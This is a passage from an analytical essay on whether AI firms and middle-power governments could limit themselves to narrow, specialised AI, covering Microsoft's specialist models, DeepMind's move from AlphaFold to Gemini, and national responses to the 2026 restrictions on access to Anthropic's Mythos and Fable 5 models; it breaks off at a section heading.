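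Something similar happened in medicine that year. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. About six months later, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4 by improving the instructions and examples they gave it, without further training.

More recent medical comparisons seem to contradict one another, partly because they compare different things. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six medical language models against general-purpose counterparts and found that medical training helped on most of the datasets. This is good evidence that specialisation helps a given model, but a hospital could instead choose a much stronger general one. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), leading general models beat even the best medical models on psychiatric tasks. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 also scored highest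 in *LiveClin* (2026), a test based on clinical cases. On a sample of 100 cases, they did slightly better than attending physicians but worse than chief physicians.

Comparisons of finished products are less one-sided. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American doctors in a blind comparison rated answers from OE, a specialised clinical tool, as more accurate, more useful and better sourced than those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions matched the needs of doctors who use this kind of tool, which may have favoured OE, and better instructions might have helped the general models. An earlier evaluation found that general models outperformed specialised tools, including OE.

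Together, these results suggest that specialisation works best on top of a strong general model. *Medmarks* likewise predicts that medical training would improve even the best general models. This is a problem for a company that builds only narrow AI, because it would have to get the general model from someone else, and its policy might forbid using one.

### What can protect a specialised firm

Low running cost is the protection with the most recent evidence, much of it from Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, argues in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that most tasks don't need a leading general model. A smaller model trained for a particular product can maintain quality at a lower cost, and some of Microsoft's small models run on older, cheaper chips.

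The comparisons in the table are Microsoft AI's own, from *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) and *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The last column shows how long each cost advantage would last if general models of the same quality became 13 times cheaper each year and Microsoft's costs stayed the same.

| Microsoft model | General model | Quality compared with general model | Cost compared with general model | Time until costs are equal |
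|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tuned for Excel (June) | GPT-5.4 | Comparable | As little as 10% (projected) | 11 months |
| MAI Code 2 (November) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% | 4 months |
| MAI Code 2 (November) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% | 14 months |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash (November) | GPT-6 Astra | Better | Under 2% | At least 18 months |

A specialised firm can stay ahead on cost only by releasing better or cheaper models every year or so. Semafor sees a market for models that do a job slightly worse but run more efficiently, because developers' total bills are rising even as the price per token falls. Microsoft also has an advantage over most specialists because it can put its models straight into Excel, PowerPoint and other products that people already use.

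Private data protects whoever owns it, which may not be the firm that makes the model. Microsoft lets customers train its models on their own work and keep the results. Microsoft AI reported that a model trained this way for the consultancy McKinsey outperformed GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. A bank or hospital with valuable records can therefore combine them with a general model and do without a specialised supplier.

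Drug discovery combines private data with laboratories, patents and regulatory approval. It also relies on data about molecules and cells, which models trained mainly on text don't handle especially well. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug for it. Xu and colleagues reported a trial of the drug in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety, so the drug is still far from being an approved medicine.

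A drug company has years of protection because a rival with a better model would still have to run its own clinical trials. But those years are expensive. Recursion, which collects images of cells in its own automated laboratories, lost $464 million in 2024 on revenue of $59 million. Approval also protects the drug rather than the method of finding it, so a company that designs drugs with general AI gets the same benefit.

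Weather forecasting is technically very well suited to narrow AI, because the data are measurements on a grid and the finished models need little computing power to run. Making money from it is harder. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a public body, began operating an AI forecasting system in February 2025. The centre found that the system was up to 20% better than physics-based models on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It publishes the forecasts free, so a private firm has to offer something extra. WindBorne Systems, which raised $15 million in 2024, for example, collects its own measurements with long-lasting balloons.

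Mathematics gives specialised firms very little protection from general AI, because the work needs no equipment and most of the literature is public. Harmonic's system Aristotle writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but so did general language models from OpenAI and Google. Harmonic still raised $120 million that November at a valuation of $1.45 billion. General models can write Lean too, so checkable proofs don't set a specialised firm apart for long.

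A robotics company needs robots and recordings of them at work, and the internet doesn't have enough of those recordings. Physical Intelligence trained its first robot-control model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and in November 2025 it raised $600 million at a valuation of $5.6 billion. Its data and equipment protect it commercially, but π0 started from PaliGemma, a Google model trained on images and text, so the company's product still depends on somebody first training a broader model.

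### Builders and resellers

Many firms that look specialised sell a general model adapted to one field. One such product is Doctorina, which interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), it builds on language models by adding task instructions, coordination between AI agents and a record of the consultation. The company selling such a product can improve it by switching to a newer general model, so it is far less likely to become obsolete than a firm that trains everything itself.

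A reseller also depends on other companies continuing to develop general AI. If every developer stopped, its product would improve more slowly, and if its supplier withdrew a model, it would need another. Suleyman advises businesses to assume that any one model could disappear, and to build products in which they can replace it. A reseller that does this can survive one developer's exit as long as another stays in general AI.

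Reselling may increase the money flowing into general AI. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than language models used on their own, yet used more than ten times as many tokens in some settings. The agents' makers would pay for those tokens. A frontier developer that switched to this kind of reselling would stop creating general models but would help pay for its rivals' next ones.

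Some of Microsoft's best specialised results also depend on general models. With MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small security model, its MDASH system beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a test of finding software flaws, at half the cost. But MDASH still sends hard tasks to OpenAI's models, as Kobsik (2026) points out in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*. Suleyman says these make up about 10% of the total. A company with only specialised AI would have to leave those tasks undone or do them less well.

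Speech transcription is a better example of a narrow product that can compete. Microsoft AI found that MAI-Transcribe-1.5 was the most accurate on average across 43 languages, ahead of systems from OpenAI and Google, although it came first in only 18 of them. But transcription is a small market compared with general AI, so a former frontier developer would need many such products to replace its old income.

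### Microsoft's year of "humanist superintelligence"

No leading developer has given up general AI for specialised systems, but Microsoft briefly seemed to be considering something similar. In November 2025 it set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejected the idea of a race to AGI and described systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real limits on their autonomy. He argued that a series of superhuman systems for particular fields would be easier to control than one that could do everything. In remarks carried by LexisNexis, he said he would focus on specialist models with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever", such as AI for designing molecules or improving battery storage.

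This was a statement of direction, not a promise to build only narrow AI. "Tend towards" allows many exceptions, and Suleyman named no ability that Microsoft would refuse to develop. His first example of what the team would build was an AI companion to help everyone learn, work and cope with daily life, which would need a very general model. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported at the time that the company planned to build frontier models and meant to catch up in the race to AGI.

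The emphasis on particular fields soon faded. In March 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* about a reorganisation that would let Suleyman concentrate on superintelligence. Suleyman wrote that the mission required Microsoft "to build frontier models, at scale", and neither man mentioned a limit to particular domains. By June, the company described humanist superintelligence as state-of-the-art AI that serves people and doesn't replace them, which would cover almost any general model. It released seven models that month, including MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, and announced a health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

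In October Microsoft finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, a general model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that this took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Suleyman, who had rejected the race to AGI eleven months earlier, told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computation to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

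Microsoft kept some of the original idea. It still sells many specialised models, and in September it opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its AI. But it now also builds its own general models, and its specialised products benefit from that work. For instance, its Excel model began as a copy of its coding model.

Microsoft had strong business reasons to change course. The March memos mention reducing the cost of running AI in its products, and *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. Microsoft had depended on OpenAI for the models in products such as Copilot, and it couldn't replace them with a system that only designs batteries. A firm that never sold general AI would face less of this pressure, so Microsoft's change of direction is better evidence of what a large, diversified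 company is likely to do than of what a drug developer would do.

Even if Suleyman's team at Microsoft had built only narrow systems, the company's shareholders would have gained from the success of general AI elsewhere. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and owns a stake in OpenAI that 凤凰网 reports may be worth more than $100 billion. Investors in an independent narrow-only company would lack this protection unless they also bought shares in its rivals. Harmonic and Physical Intelligence show that investors will fund specialised AI, but neither company asked them to give up an existing general-AI business.

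There is less evidence about whether such firms could attract staff. Microsoft seems to expect ambition to draw researchers, since Suleyman ended his July article on cheap specialised models by offering applicants "a roadmap to build the world's most powerful AI models". A company that builds only narrow AI couldn't make that offer, but it could still attract people who care most about a particular science, or who, like Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic, don't want to contribute to the race.

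## Google DeepMind's move from science systems to Gemini

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, made its name with systems for games and science. It already had AlphaFold when it moved into general products, so it had far more specialised work to protect than Microsoft did. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with a second research group to speed up work on general AI. The case is a useful test of whether a leading laboratory can stay specialised while rivals sell general models, although DeepMind had never promised to avoid general AI.

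### From Go to proteins

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and still runs it. He told Fortune (2026) that its mission was "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else". Google bought the company in 2014. Cleo Abram says Hassabis sold to Google because it promised to let DeepMind concentrate on scientific research (*The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, a 2026 interview with Hassabis).

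DeepMind built game-playing systems first. In March 2016 its AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from records of human games, then searched through possible moves to find better ones. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and no human games. It played 100,000 games against itself, and DeepMind used the results to train a slightly better version, which then did the same. Hassabis says 16 or 17 rounds of this took it from making random moves to playing better than the world champion, in chess as well as Go.

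Hassabis cared about how broad an AI system's abilities were. He told Abram that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, never seemed like proper AI to him because it couldn't even play noughts and crosses. He took AlphaGo's victory as the signal to start on scientific problems. According to the University of Cambridge, the organisers of a long-running contest in protein-structure prediction declared in November 2020 that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem. DeepMind later released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins for free.

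Hassabis now wants to bring ideas from AlphaGo and AlphaZero into Gemini, Google's family of general models, because he thinks such models still can't search and plan well enough. Research on narrow systems can therefore speed up work on general AI. Before publishing its methods, a developer that builds only narrow AI would have to consider whether they could help rivals build general AI faster.

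### Google holds back its chatbots

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google later built a conversational model, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked whether this had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur reports. He also acknowledged that chatbots met "a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022).

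Google co-founder Sergey Brin later said that the company "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the transformer paper, and was "too scared" to offer people chatbots that "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

These reasons for caution were mostly commercial, and they were fragile. A company that withholds a product for fear of embarrassment has much less to fear once a rival's customers put up with the same faults. Hassabis gave Abram a similar account. He said Google had "fairly equivalent systems" when ChatGPT came out, but the people building them were so aware of the flaws that they didn't realise how useful the public would still find the systems.

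Google's caution also didn't keep the technology off the market. OpenAI built on the transformer, which anyone could read about, and released a chatbot first. In the first-system model, Google's caution delayed the first release only until OpenAI's product was ready.

Google responded quickly to ChatGPT's popularity. By the start of February 2023, it had ordered an AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023). On 20 April, it announced the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI laboratory, under Hassabis. It released the first Gemini models that December, a little over a year after ChatGPT came out.

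The official announcements did not mention OpenAI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining the two groups' talent with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. The Next Web reported that the two laboratories had become rivals within the company, so Google might have had reason to combine them even without ChatGPT.

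In a memo to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis wrote that building more capable and general AI safely meant solving very hard problems, and that for this "we need to work with greater speed". But in an interview the previous November, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, he had advised against "moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis also compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

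### "In the lab for longer"

In 2025 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed "in the lab for longer" while he did more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. Abram read him the remark and asked what the change of direction had gained and lost. He accepted her account and described his ideal in more detail.

He would have had the world's best scientists build AGI together, as physicists work together at CERN, the European laboratory, and understand each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile the public would have benefited from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which could bring cures, new materials or new sources of energy.

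Hassabis has an obvious reason to say he never wanted a race that his company is winning. But his remark is more credible because he was already urging caution in the November 2022 interview, before the race became so intense. He also sees advantages in how things turned out, because progress is faster, people can get used to AI in stages, and millions of users expose faults that a company's own testers would miss.

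He wanted to delay general products while continuing to work on AGI, and his narrow systems would have used general methods developed along the way. Narrow-only restraint goes further, because a company would have to give up the AGI research as well.

### The specialised work that continued

DeepMind continued its scientific work when it took on Gemini. It released AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is likely to be harmful. Hassabis says AlphaGenome is the best system of its kind but probably not yet accurate enough to guide treatment. The laboratory also works on nuclear fusion, quantum computing and new materials.

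Alphabet, Google's parent, has a separate company for drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs. Knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug. Isomorphic's systems propose a chemical compound, predict how strongly it will attach to the target, and check whether it would also attach to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. They then adjust the compound and repeat, leaving laboratory tests until the end. Hassabis told Abram that the company had 18 or 19 drug programmes, in areas including cancer and heart disease. He said in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) that he hopes to cut the discovery stage from years to months.

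So a laboratory can enter the general-AI race and keep a serious specialised programme, though it is harder to tell how much the programme lost. Hassabis did not reserve any share of staff or chips for science in his merger memo, and a list of projects can stay long while the people and computing power behind it shrink. His own job changed a great deal when he became responsible for Google's consumer AI as well as its research.

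### Specialised and general systems in mathematics

DeepMind's specialised and general systems are easiest to compare in mathematics, because both have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. DeepMind entered two specialised systems in 2024. A year later it entered Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general model that explores several solutions at once.

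| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points (out of 42) | 28 | 35 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold |
| Form of the problems | Translated by people into formal language | Official text |
| Time taken | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contest's 4.5 hours |

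AlphaProof depended partly on general AI. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a Gemini model first translated about a million problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, using AlphaZero's learning method, and trained on every proof that passed Lean's check. This training helped it solve harder problems.

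Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the team gave Gemini extra training on mathematical problem-solving and proofs, a collection of good solutions, and general hints about olympiad problems. The two years' problems also differed. Like Gemini, Harmonic's specialised system Aristotle solved five of the 2025 problems, so the general model had caught up with the best specialised systems that year but had not overtaken them.

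*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reported a better-controlled comparison. The team built an agent that could use AlphaProof and kept a pool of partial proofs, ranking them and developing the promising ones. It solved nine of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. The team then gave those nine to a much simpler agent, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, read Lean's error messages and tried again. The simpler agent solved all nine, though it cost more than the first agent on the harder ones.

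Tsoukalas and colleagues chose problems that the elaborate agent had already solved, which favoured that agent, but the simple agent solved them all too. AlphaProof and the pool of partial proofs saved money on hard problems, but none of the nine solutions required them. The paper describes a "shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops" as language models improve. Aarhus University, where one of the paper's authors works, likewise says that the strongest systems for research mathematics are typically agents built on general models.

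By the end of 2026, general models were producing major results. On 25 November, Google posted six mathematics papers that Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4, had produced from the problem statements without any human mathematician (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*). A week later, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

The conjecture concerns number systems called quadratic fields. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in many quadratic fields, and a finite set of elements called the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for every odd prime ℓ, the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields contain on average exactly 2 elements whose ℓth power is 1.

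Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, nobody had shown even that the average was finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that a finite average requires the total count, over all fields up to size X, to grow no faster than X itself. The best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed it to grow slightly faster than X^(5/4). The new 191-page paper proves that the average is exactly 2.

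The mathematical agent Cogentic found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Cogentic and also used a second agent, Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, which verified them. In 2024, people had to translate even school-level problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

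General models took over nearly all the work of DeepMind's specialised mathematics systems in less than two and a half years. Mathematics suits general models unusually well, partly because a computer can check the answers. DeepMind still builds separate systems for proteins and DNA, so the same change has not happened across science.

### Why the laboratory changed course

DeepMind turned to Gemini before general models had become the better scientific tool, so that doesn't explain the move. In July 2024, 15 months after the merger, the laboratory's olympiad entry was still a pair of specialised systems. Its leaders may have expected general models to overtake specialised ones eventually, but the results that support this view came later.

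A more modest technical explanation is better supported. Hassabis says he and his colleagues had thought language would need one to three more breakthroughs, but transformers with some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough. General AI was therefore closer than DeepMind had planned for, which made it more attractive to build regardless of what competitors were doing.

DeepMind had also wanted to build general AI from the start. Hassabis begins his merger memo by recalling that in 2010 many people thought general AI was science fiction, and AlphaZero was a deliberate step from a system for one game towards a method for many. Gemini changed the laboratory's products and pace much more than its goal. This makes DeepMind's move weaker evidence about what happens when a company restricts itself to narrow AI, because a company that doesn't want to build general AI would not have had the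 same motive to change course.

Competition still best explains the timing. Google had had the transformer for five years and had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, yet it reorganised its research within five months of ChatGPT's release. Hassabis describes a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that everyone is locked into, and says rivalry between the United States and China adds to it.

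Part of that pressure came from Google's ownership of DeepMind. ChatGPT threatened to replace some uses of Google's search engine, a business Google had to defend. An independent laboratory that sold only scientific tools would have had no such business to protect, though it would have had to raise its own money. Google could respond quickly because it had kept developing general models in private. A company that had stopped developing them would have found it much harder to reverse that decision.

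Even the slower route to AGI that Hassabis says he wanted depended on people at rival laboratories agreeing to take it too, because a project like CERN works only if the leading scientists join it.

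## Middle powers that rent general AI from abroad

Most middle powers have no laboratory like DeepMind to withdraw from the race, and DeepMind itself, though based in Britain, has an American owner. Middle powers therefore lose little by restricting themselves to narrow AI. They were unlikely to reach the frontier of general AI, and they can spend the money they would have used to pursue it on specialised systems for their hospitals, ports and factories.

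Their restraint also removes very little risk. In the proportional model, if a state accounts for 1% of the world's general-AI effort and that effort is of average danger, stopping it lowers total risk by at most 1%. In the first-system model, a state that far behind does not change the risk by stopping.

The bigger problem is that a middle power will depend on general models rented from abroad unless its policy also forbids using them, and its payments will help fund the race it has stayed out of. India has no frontier developer, but Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that it is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates.

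### Four national strategies

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion to spend over five years. The largest share pays for computing power that Indian researchers and start-ups can use cheaply, and the mission also supports Indian general models. Indian businesses still rely heavily on AI rented from abroad. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees.

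South Korea set aside about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget, and the government has chosen teams of Korean companies to build national general models. Korean firms also use American models, and Anthropic has opened an office in Seoul.

The European Union is concentrating on computing capacity. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe has some developers of general models, such as France's Mistral, but its companies and governments rent the most capable models from the United States.

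Britain also rents the leading models it uses, but it has built an unusual ability to test them. AISI helped examine the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before release. The 2025 Spending Review gave £2 billion to the government's wider AI plan, including up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies.

These sums are small compared with what the leaders spend. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026). That is about 40 times South Korea's AI budget for 2026 and more than 1,000 times India's average yearly spending. This compares private money with public money, but the gap is so wide that none of the four seems likely to reach the frontier alone.

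None of these four strategies is narrow-only, since all leave room for domestic general models. Douglas Rediker's proposal in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) comes closer. He argues that no middle power can match the United States or China, but that several together can keep a real choice of technology. Under his approach, which he calls "modular sovereignty", a country keeps an alternative supplier or system at the most important points, such as computing, data and models, and accepts dependence elsewhere.

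According to Huxiu's summary, Rediker wants middle powers to concentrate on AI for physical systems like power grids and ports. Buyers of such AI care about reliability, legal control and private operating data as well as model quality. Governments could help new suppliers by promising to buy from them, much as launch orders helped Airbus. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, or 13.6% of the bloc's output, so even a small share would be a large market for specialised firms.

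### How access to Mythos opened and closed

A foreign supplier's terms can change quickly, as they did in 2026. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic that April limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and AISI was able to test Mythos, but Haeck and Clark (2026) reported in *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* that the company left out many European regulators.

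Countries outside the programme still got some protection, because its members maintain software used worldwide. By June, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But an excluded government could not use the model to check its own tax system or its banks' private code.

Excluded governments mostly responded by asking for access. India's finance minister met bank leaders on 23 April to assess the danger, ThePrint reported. Indian officials later asked Anthropic to host its models in India, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026). European Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to request access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

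By 11 May, OpenAI was already in talks to give the Commission access to its own new model that could find and exploit software flaws, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. This was displacement on a small scale, since one company's caution gave a competitor an opening.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to its Mythos model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Anthropic had also agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

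Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models it had just released. Fable 5 was released for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected security partners. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

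No foreign customer had caused this. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws.

Anthropic's older general models remained available during the shutdown, and some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview. According to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, ENISA lost its access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

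Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while foreign partners waited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had lifted its controls on both models, but Gupta reports that Washington kept the controls on Mythos 5. Either way, India still didn't have Mythos 5 in early July.

By then India had stopped relying on a favourable answer. Its IT ministry was testing critical software with other models, which the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, described as 60–70% as capable as Mythos. He also wanted government departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. The ministry was also speeding up work on Indian frontier models, so restricting access to a dangerous model had given India a reason to build general AI.

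A government can more easily defend a narrow-only policy to its voters if it can count on renting general AI from abroad. Each time a supplier suddenly withdraws access, the domestic case for a national general model, even a poor one, gets stronger. This is a problem for anyone who wants middle powers to stay out of the race.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese models are the obvious alternative to American ones, but China may restrict them too. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and let companies export the other 26 under restrictions.

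The banned AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems. Most foreign customers would not have expected to buy these. The restrictions on deploying models abroad matter more to them, because a hospital or ministry may want to run a model on its own machines.

The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

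These exceptions help renters less than they appear to. A supplier can end access through a website or programming interface in an afternoon, as Anthropic did in June. A model installed on a customer's own machines keeps running, but the draft would control that kind of deployment. The exemption for public technology protects open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but access to their successors would depend on how China's officials apply the simpler licensing.

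Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The revision is only a draft, so its effect could be slight. But a middle power that had planned to use Chinese models if Washington cut off access to American ones now has to consider that it could lose access to both.

### Price, surveillance and lost skills

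High prices are probably a smaller danger than the supplier cutting off access. A supplier can charge only for its model's advantage over the best cheap alternative. Prices for a given level of performance fall so fast that a country that can manage with last year's abilities will pay little. A country that needs the newest model, perhaps to defend its networks against attackers who have it, has much less bargaining power.

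Renting also gives the supplier information about its customers. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but if a ministry used the model to look for security flaws in its own software, a foreign company would hold a record of those flaws for a month. Indian officials worried that sensitive information on foreign-hosted systems could come under another country's jurisdiction.

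The loss of local skill is slower and harder to measure. A country that buys all its general AI may train few people who can judge a model, adapt it or notice that it has become worse. It would then struggle to use a second supplier even if one existed. Gupta reports that Indian companies that change models need new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification, so they are unlikely to switch back quickly.

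That reluctance hurts suppliers too. If a three-week interruption sends customers to open models for years, an American company has a strong commercial reason to lobby against the next one. This gives a large market like India some protection, but a small country very little.

### What could secure access

Of the proposed remedies, open-weight models offer the best protection against an order like the one in June, because nobody can withdraw them. Indian companies have been considering two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which can run more cheaply on Indian machines and which users can retrain freely. Jaspreet Bindra, an AI consultant quoted by Gupta, warns that Washington might treat widespread use of them as a geopolitical signal.

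Open models lag behind closed ones, which matters little for writing reports but a lot for security. AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that a somewhat weaker model might miss every important flaw, so Krishnan's figure of 60–70% may be less reassuring than it sounds.

Hosting a foreign model locally, as India requested in May, would probably have failed the test. The order applied to people based on their nationality, wherever they were, so running the model on computers in Mumbai would not have exempted Indian users.

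An ordinary contract would not have helped either, because a company cannot promise that its government will let it deliver. Only the government could guarantee that. Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal, wants India to ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least a transparent system based on agreements such as Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Published rules would make access more predictable, but the US government could still change them. In 2025 it imposed and then withdrew a licence requirement for one of Nvidia's chips.

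Shared regional computing gives countries somewhere to run open models and train specialised ones. It doesn't supply a frontier model, and most of the chips would still come from American designers. It is also slow to build. Europe's gigafactories are due to start in mid-2028, and Japan's Noetra project expects its main general model that year and its robot models in the 2030 financial year. If METR's trend continued until mid-2028, AI time horizons would double about five times, making them roughly 32 times as long. A project that aimed to match today's models would then be far behind when it opened.

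Supply-chain leverage is the only remedy that gives the United States a self-interested reason to keep access open. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends that countries find a chokepoint, a product or service that frontier AI needs and that others cannot easily replace. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

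How much a country needs such leverage depends on the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a renter can use open models and concentrate on applying them well. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the leading country is able to restrict its best models and has a reason to do so. Winter-Levy calls this "Chokepoint World" and judges leverage most valuable there but useful in almost every case.

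Building a chokepoint takes decades, though. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors long before anyone knew how much AI would need them, and a country that starts now has to guess what AI will need later. The United States also already has some control over the goods that an ally might threaten to withhold, because its export rules can apply to some chip equipment made abroad with American technology.

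A country can also offer something instead of threatening to withhold it. The analyst Anton Leicht suggests that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. The economist Caffarra replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would deepen Europe's dependence. She is equally critical of an earlier proposal that Europe seek access by offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to build data centres there.

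Caffarra has a strong point about timing. Europe would hand over the data and subsidies early, while its access would remain at Washington's discretion for years. The deal would be less one-sided if Europe released its data in stages and stopped whenever it lost access. But the American company would keep whatever its models had already learned.

### Leverage for access and leverage for restraint

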